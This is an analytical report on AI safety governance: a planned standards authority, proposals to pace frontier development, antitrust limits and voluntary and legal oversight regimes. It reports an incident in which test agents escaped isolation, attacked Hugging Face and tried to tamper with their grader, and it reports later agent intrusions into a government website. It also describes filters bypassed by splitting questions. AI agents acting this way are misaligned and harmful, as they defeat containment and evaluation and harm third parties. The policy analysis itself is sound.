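Amodei would rather give the power to the government. In June he called for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal authority to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service, and manufacturers can't opt out. Amodei's preference is consistent with Anthropic's part in the Authority, since a company can want a law and accept a private body until it gets one.

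Congress would have to create the agency, and Thomas argues that it would probably create a weaker one than Amodei wants. He says a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He also argues that no federal agency can now be truly independent, because the president can dismiss its leaders at will, a power that doesn't extend to a private board.

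After the February ban on federal use of its technology and the June shutdown, Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about political control. A government agency with the power to block unsafe models could use it against a safe model from a company the president dislikes. But a private body wouldn't remove this danger, because the government would keep its export-control powers. It could still shut down a model, as it did Fable 5, even if the model had passed all the Authority's tests. The R Street Institute, a think tank, has warned that officials could use these powers against any company that becomes "inconvenient", TechCentral reports.

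The two designs are also more alike than they seem, because both combine industry expertise with government enforcement. The FAA relies on manufacturers' own employees to do much of its certification work, and Hassabis's body would eventually have kept failed models off the American market. The companies' current plan has industry expertise but no government enforcement.

### What the Authority could change in the race

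The Authority could contribute most by defining compliance. Its three founders have very different rules for models that can help with cyberattacks, and they could agree on a common threshold without waiting for Congress, if competition law allows it. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. They recommend certifying a company's process and its continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date. That advice is sensible, but the certificate would share a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which doesn't measure the model itself.

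Verification is weaker in the current plan. Developers now decide for each release what outside evaluators may see, usually under confidentiality agreements. Even a qualified auditor can't report on a model the company won't show. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting several years of funding and access in one binding agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

Good verification could be enough if the race is an assurance game. In the earlier example, each developer had to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would test. If there are three developers and one rushing is enough to spoil the outcome for the others, each has to be more than two-thirds confident that both of its rivals will test. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, that requires about 82 per cent confidence in each, or about 90 per cent with five developers. Trustworthy inspectors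 could plausibly raise confidence that far, but in a prisoner's dilemma the Authority would also need penalties.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that standards work without penalties. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said, according to TechCentral. One of his counterexamples is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. It can't fine countries, but banks become wary of those on its blacklist.

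The Authority could try something similar by publicly naming developers that fail and leaving customers and insurers to react. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that comply. That would be a real incentive, but the Pentagon is unlikely to enforce such a rule after its dispute with Anthropic.

### Would it mainly protect its founders?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect, The Straits Times reported. When Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that lobbying for both regulation and an exemption could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

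Standards can favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up making $100 million a year in sales.

Hassabis's design meets this objection partly by exempting models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. The exemption depends on the model, so a small company that built a frontier model would still have to submit it. Thomas argues that the costs would be minor compared with what such a company spends on computing. That is true while reaching the frontier is very expensive, but it would be less true of a company that found a much cheaper way to get there, and the authority's founders have the most to fear from that kind of competitor.

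Hassabis also wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. But he proposed these protections in July, and the reports about the Authority don't say that the companies have kept the independent majority. According to those reports, the Authority itself would decide which models need assessment. Even Thomas, who favours self-regulation, would leave that decision to a government supervisor, because established companies have an interest in setting the criteria to suit themselves.

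At launch, though, the Authority could hardly raise an outsider's costs, since outsiders could ignore it. Only members would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results. The objection becomes much stronger if governments or large customers start to require the Authority's approval. That requirement would also make the Authority useful against careless outsiders, but any standard strong enough to restrain them could burden harmless rivals too. The founders should therefore agree on the makeup of the board and the threshold before the approval becomes valuable.

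Rules that suit the founders might be too lax as well as too strict. For example, the founders could write a test that all their own models pass easily but that takes a newcomer months of paperwork. Such a test would protect their market without making anyone safer.

Other governments may not trust the standards body either. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to resist letting an American, industry-funded body judge international standards, and suggest reserving seats for those allies. TechCentral, a South African publication, complains that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets.

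### Meta, open models and China

Meta is the most prominent American company opposed to the idea. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Authority's standards might cover them later if their models become capable enough. xAI is also not a founder, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, praised Hassabis's framework and has proposed that competing developers test each other's models.

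Chinese developers are even harder to include. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, took it as a sign that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Hassabis wants the standards to apply to frontier models from every country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make a Chinese developer submit one, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

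Thomas would instead regulate the companies that offer foreign models to American customers. A law could bar cloud providers and resellers from supplying a foreign model until the self-regulatory body had certified the version they offer. For open-weight models, the government could keep a register of versions that had passed its tests. A business that used a registered model would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't weakened its safeguards.

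Thomas admits that determined individuals could get round these rules, but he expects businesses to account for most use and much of the risk. That is plausible for accidents but less convincing for deliberate attacks, because a criminal can download a model and run it privately without declaring anything.

A private authority can't impose rules like these on cloud providers, so its members would at first have to compete with outsiders that skip the review. A founder that waits 30 days keeps its place in the rankings if every outsider is more than 30 days behind, but loses it if Meta or Moonshot is only ten days behind. The founders are therefore most likely to stay in the Authority while they are well ahead of everyone else.

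## An agreed slowdown and competition law

A common test lets every developer move as fast as it can, provided its models pass. In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for a pacing agreement as well, in which competitors would slow the growth of AI capabilities together so that safety work could keep up. American competition law may forbid such an agreement.

### An incident, a letter and an essay

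In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. According to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. The damage was small, but OpenAI had lost control of its models during the test.

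OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the number had reached 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause.

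The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the classic prisoner's dilemma, but it fits an assurance game equally well. A developer that slows down alone loses in both games, and the signatories didn't say in the letter whether a developer would still want to speed up once everyone else had slowed down.

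On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down now. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as the one in July, could do enormous damage. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

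Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that he didn't explain how he arrived at that forecast. The newspaper's other article asks whether anyone needs a global agreement to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment. That is a fair question about the July attack, which better containment might have prevented. But containment wouldn't address Amodei's first concern, that development may outpace researchers' ability to understand what they are building.

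Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling advanced models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that "an extra year or two" of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want to halt training.

### What has become of the three steps

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

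| Step | Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Independent assessors get lasting, employee-like access to every frontier developer | At work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same |
| **Coordination among developers** | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace | A standards authority is planned; no agreed limit on pace |
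| **Agreement between governments** | Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states | A US-Chinese incident hotline; no agreed limit on pace |

Only the first step has made much progress. In October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began working inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also has earlier-stage arrangements with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture.

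At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the announcement. Six weeks is a substantial delay, since the leading model typically stays ahead for about seven. But METR had reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its earlier pace.

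### Why a speed limit is harder to agree on than a test

Suppose two developers agree to run the same two-week test before each release. A developer that secretly skips the test gains two weeks. If they instead agree to delay their next models by ten weeks, a developer that secretly keeps to its original schedule gains ten weeks, which is longer than most leads last. The agreement creates this opportunity, because the cheat gains only if the other developer waits.

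Passing a test can also help a company sell its product, while waiting rarely does. The parties to a slowdown also need to agree on what to limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. To apply that definition, developers would have to agree on how to measure capability, and such measurements went out of date quickly in the earlier cases. The law firm Holland & Knight lists three other options from Amodei's proposal: the amount of computing used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

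Release dates are the easiest thing to check because they are public. But delaying releases might not slow the race inside companies, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Unreleased models can also cause harm, as when July's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from misuse of the new models but do little about Amodei's first concern.

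A limit on training compute would apply earlier in development, but it would become looser as methods improved. If developers needed half as much computing each year to get the same result, a fixed limit would still let them double their effective compute every year. To offset these gains, they would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

The use of AI in AI research is closest to what worries Amodei, but it is also the hardest to measure from outside. METR could estimate Anthropic's speedup only because the company gave it unreleased test scores and access to its researchers. Anthropic then removed the details of what was driving the speedup from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This is a problem for any pacing agreement, because rivals may learn how to exceed the limit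 from the same evidence that shows a company is keeping to it.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, ties the slowdown to a test instead of setting a permanent limit on the pace of development. When a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and other developers pause related work. All of them resume once adequate precautions are in place, so the slowdown has a clear beginning and end. But because one company's failed test also pauses work at the others, each company has a reason to prefer that nobody test too thoroughly.

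### Evaluators whom rivals can believe

A developer can promise to slow down, but its rivals can't see its training runs. An embedded evaluator can. In the assurance game at the start, A should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will. Suppose A begins by thinking there is an even chance that B will keep to the agreed pace. An evaluator inside B would discover and publish a breach 70 per cent of the time, and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator reports no breach, A's confidence rises to

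0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77 per cent

and A can safely keep to the pace too. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, A's confidence would rise to exactly two-thirds, which is not quite enough. So the evaluator can miss quite a lot and still make the difference, but if B can usually hide things from it, its silence is worth little.

Even a perfect evaluator helps only if the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, because it works by making retaliation faster. In the earlier example, where the response took three rounds, cheating was a losing strategy only if the race lasted more than six rounds. If an evaluator exposes the breach after one round, cheating is a losing strategy in any race longer than two.

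These benefits depend on what the evaluators may see and publish. CNA reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion matters for pacing because a better architecture can speed up progress without more computing power. Anthropic says it will try to share such information when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as SecureBio, need approval before they publish anything, so their silence should give a rival little reassurance.

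The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the original commitment but complains that the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Trump's adviser David Sacks has called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Faculty's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its work directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding should eventually replace this (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). More than 100 AI researchers responded with a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator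 or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

METR's November report is some evidence that METR is independent. Anthropic let METR publish it even though its message was unwelcome for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But McCandlish says this review was separate from the embedded programme, so the programme has not yet had a comparable test.

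### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow down together could count as a restriction of output. A court would be more likely to allow companies to fund safety research jointly while each set its own timetable.

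Safety is not a promising defence for an agreed slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents the authorities from weighing any other benefit against competition.

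The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the authorities in advance risks paying only for the losses it causes, instead of the usual triple damages. Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that limits what members research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

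A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable review would not stop a competitor or customer from suing, though a court might find the review persuasive.

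Woodward also alluded to a 2014 statement by the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and not companies' prices, output or plans. The table compares three agreements that AI developers might make, using the statement as a starting point.

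| Agreement | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing a vulnerability** | Each company fixes the flaw and keeps its own plans | Low, if they exchange only technical details |
| **Adopting a common test** | Companies share a definition of safety but still compete on speed | Moderate; higher if the test shuts out rivals |
| **Agreeing a release delay** | Customers wait, and no company can win them by being early | High, and possibly illegal per se |

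The boundary between the last two is blurred. If each company decides for itself what to do about a bad result, the test is close to ordinary standards work. If all of them promise not to release a model until it passes, the test can also delay releases, and the legal risk rises. But the test would be useful against a careless developer only if companies make that promise. A company that decides alone may still delay its own model for as long as it likes.

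### The dispute over an exemption

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). The companies have reason to want one, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place, and proposing a joint slowdown may expose it to a lawsuit. Even if the company expected to win in court, its lawyers might advise against starting the discussion.

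FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson used the term "moat-digging" to mean that regulation combined with an exemption could protect established companies from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a similar objection to compulsory audits, and adds that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. Amodei has since said that new rules should not weaken liability and that complying with them should not protect a company from claims.

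The charge is stronger against regulation than against the exemption. A slowdown that binds only the leaders would do little to protect them from competition, because everybody else could catch up. They would gain protection if the law then imposed the same burdens on their followers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* emphasises that Amodei wants regulation to cover all American frontier developers, including those unwilling to cooperate. But a slowdown that left out the unwilling developers would soon fail, so his request is consistent with both a sincere safety plan and a self-serving one. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting an exemption to a fixed period and to talks with officials present, and by excluding any discussion of prices or customers.

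Many antitrust specialists think no exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt business reviews. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

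The argument that "no exemption is needed" is persuasive for sharing vulnerabilities and probably for common tests. For an agreed delay, however, it comes close to arguing that the companies should not make the agreement. Kanter made that point when he argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. His claim is about incentives, and it is correct only if a developer can slow down alone without losing too much.

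Sacks made the same argument more bluntly. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission, and that their exposure to lawsuits already gives them a reason to do so. But two companies can still face a prisoner's dilemma. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. Such an agreement between the two leading competitors could violate the Sherman Act, and encouragement from a presidential adviser doesn't make it legal.

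If Congress set the limit itself, developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, so they would not need an exemption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could take over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

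### How much time a slowdown could buy

Even a legal and well-enforced agreement would leave out some developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models.

Suppose the leaders halve their speed while the followers keep theirs. The followers gain half a month of progress every month, so they close the four-month gap in eight months. By then the leaders have made four months of progress instead of eight, so the frontier is delayed by four months. If the leaders stop completely, the followers catch up in four months, and the delay is again four months. However much the leaders slow down, the delay by the time the followers catch up equals the leaders' initial lead.

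Amodei wants three to six times that, which he could get if the followers slowed down too. The next table assumes the leaders work at half speed.

| Followers' speed | Months until they catch up | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 8 | 4 months |
| **75%** | 16 | 8 months |
| **67%** | 24 | 12 months |
| **58%** | 48 | 24 months |
| **50% or less** | Never | No fixed limit |

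Followers might slow down because they depend on the leaders. Some train their models on the outputs of better models, a technique called distillation, and would have less to learn from if the leaders released less. Leaders also show which methods work, which saves followers from paying for failed experiments. And a company spending heavily to keep up might welcome the chance to spend less.

But this dependence would mostly slow followers after they had caught up. Until then, they could still copy what the leaders had already done, and they would have a rare chance to take the lead. Suppose the leaders stop, and the followers catch up in four months and then advance the frontier at half the old speed. The total delay would reach a year only after another 16 months, when the followers would be eight months of progress ahead. The leaders would surely have abandoned the slowdown long before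 then.

The real lead may be longer than four months, because Epoch AI's estimate compares released models and developers have better ones they haven't released. If the leaders' unreleased models are three months ahead of their released ones, and followers release their best work immediately, the lead is seven months. It would be much shorter if a developer close to the frontier, such as Google or Meta, stayed outside the agreement.

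Amodei would try to lengthen the lead through tighter controls on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that go to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each extra month of lead could allow about a month of delay. Without these measures, the leaders might still use a four-month slowdown to fix a specific danger. It would last almost three times as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November, but well short of a year or two.

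### Washington and Beijing

A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that criticism easy to make. The controls give China a reason to refuse a slowdown, though they would also give American developers more time if it refused.

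After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for the reporting channel and for encouraging further cooperation. These steps do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

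Shared information about incidents could still be useful. In the race model, two developers that disagreed about the risk of a disaster both ended up unsafe, even though one would have preferred to be careful, and governments may be in the same position. A hotline could bring their estimates of the risk closer if both sides report honestly. Verifying a limit on pace would require far more access. Anthropic hesitates to show its model architecture even to six evaluators it chose itself, and a treaty might require each country to admit inspectors the other trusts.

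## From voluntary pledges to legal minimums: the White House accord, California, Illinois and Australia

No government has limited the pace of AI development, but several have tried to influence how developers control and test their models. Some have asked for voluntary pledges, which bind only the companies that make them, and only for as long as those companies choose. Others are moving towards a legal minimum, a safety requirement that every covered developer must meet, including any that would rather rush.

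### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers" that each company promised to put in place. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model during training and use for signs that it is helping with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that keep it from breaking into other systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure these controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

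The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could still pass, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The accord has no penalties, and no government agency supervises it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". But Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

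The accord has better membership than its rivals. All five of the best-known American frontier developers signed it, including Meta and xAI, which are not founders of the planned Standards Authority. They may have signed readily because it required little of them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the companies, argues that every signatory already had all four layers. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

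On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The date for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the date for setting the standards they would need for an audit.

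The dates at least make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But if the auditors' reports stay secret, the audits will do little to reassure rivals, who will know only that each company has hired an auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

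### The Paris call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants for talks that produced a second voluntary text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, and four civil society organisations also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

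The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, BetaKit reported. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* doesn't list their countries among the signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris call.

The Paris signatories promised more openness. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale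 harm, including cross-border harm, and to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Unlike secret audits, a public repository could show each developer how its rivals' models had performed. However, the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Google and Meta, two of the developers whose results rivals would most want to see, are also under no obligation to supply any.

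### When a broken promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, the FTC has to identify a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that matters to the consumer's decision (Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, 2026).

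The Biden administration had obtained similar pledges from AI companies in 2023. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a legal commentary, argues that the FTC could enforce some of them because company officials had publicly affirmed them at the White House. Many of the promises were vague or concerned the future, but the commitment to test models was specific enough to act on. American states have nearly identical powers under their own consumer protection laws.

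Suppose a developer announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls when no auditor has examined them, and business customers choose its model partly for that reason. The announcement would probably meet all three parts of the test. If the developer had promised only "robust" controls, the FTC would first have to establish what "robust" meant. If the developer openly left the accord, as Anthropic openly withdrew its pause pledge, customers who bought the model afterwards could hardly claim that the old promise had misled them.

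Deception law therefore penalises false claims about safety rather than unsafe development. A company can avoid the risk by being careful, but also by promising less or using vaguer words. The penalty for a first offence may be mild, since the FTC usually begins with an order to stop and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and executives' testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The administration has told the agency not to burden AI innovation unduly. But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that although the agency brings fewer cases about what AI products can do, it still pursues companies for false claims about them. A false claim about an audit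 would fit that approach.

### Enacted laws and proposals

Three state laws go beyond pledges. California's SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. Its AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois's SB 315 covers the audits themselves, and Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits, since other state laws mostly require transparency plans and reports of serious incidents.

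California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the two California laws in autumn 2026 and ordered state agencies to implement them quickly. On 18 November he also published proposals for further legislation, Random Lengths News reported. One would make independent testing compulsory, which suggests that the new laws mainly provide qualified assessors whom many developers don't have to use. His expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote with Askell and Brundage the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers.

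Australia had announced its own plans eight days earlier. Agents run by OpenAI had infiltrated a government health website, and the government considered the company's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes six proposed duties for frontier developers, including security controls, published safety frameworks and independent evaluation. The table compares the two sets of proposals, neither of which was law in early December.

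| | California | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | The state | The government, through its AI Standards |
| **Who checks** | Independent testers, from training to deployment | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce the rules |
| **If something goes wrong** | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Companies must notify the government rapidly |
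| **Penalty** | Emergency shutdown; no fines announced | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |
| **Limit on development** | The state could cap the use of AI to build its own successors | None |
| **Start date** | None | None |

Both governments would stop companies from defining adequate safety for themselves, which the White House accord still lets them do. Testing from training onwards would also cover the period when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

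California's proposed cap comes closest to a pacing agreement, though the state would have to measure how much of a company's research AI was doing. Its shutdown power would limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it might do little to deter companies from skipping tests, because doing so usually doesn't lead to an emergency.

The Australian plan leaves open what happens to a company that reports its own mistakes. The government has agreed to explore "limited use protections" for incident reports. These restrict how authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. A parliamentary committee had recommended broader protections of this kind. Without them, a developer that discovers an unauthorised intrusion before anyone else might decide it is safer to say nothing. But protections that are too broad would let companies escape penalties by reporting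 their own mistakes.

### One audit, from licence to certificate

In the usual design for independent verification, the government decides what outcome a model must achieve and licenses private assessors to check that it does. The assessors choose their own methods, and each developer picks an assessor and pays for the audit. This lets assessors change their tests whenever the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee.

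Suppose the state decides that no model may give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. An assessor applies for a licence by explaining how it would test for this, who its owners are and who else pays it. A developer then hires the licensed assessor to examine a new model, and provides both the version it plans to sell and one with the filters switched off.

The assessor's biologists spend three weeks trying to get dangerous help. They find that the filters block direct questions but miss the same questions when a user splits them into harmless-looking pieces. The developer improves the filters, the biologists try again, and after five weeks the assessor issues a certificate. The state receives the test records and may later ask another team to repeat some of the work.

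The word "substantial" is the weak point. One assessor might consider the first version of the filters good enough because a user would need some knowledge of biology to split up the questions. Another might refuse a certificate even after the filters were repaired. If both interpretations are defensible, the developer can hire the assessor whose interpretation it prefers.

### Competition on leniency

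Suppose a strict assessor finds a serious fault in 30 per cent of the models it examines and a lenient one finds a fault in 10 per cent. If each fault delays release by six weeks, the average delay is 1.8 weeks with the strict assessor and 0.6 weeks with the lenient one. If each week of delay costs the developer $50 million, hiring the lenient assessor saves the developer an average of $60 million per model. A difference of $1 million or $2 million in the assessors' fees would hardly matter, so assessors would compete mainly on leniency.

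Some developers would still choose the strict assessor, perhaps because they fear lawsuits over undetected faults or have customers who recognise a better certificate. But the companies most willing to cut safety would have the most to gain from a lenient assessor. Mondaq raises a milder version of this concern about the White House accord, noting that an auditor chosen and paid by the company is obviously different from one appointed by a government agency.

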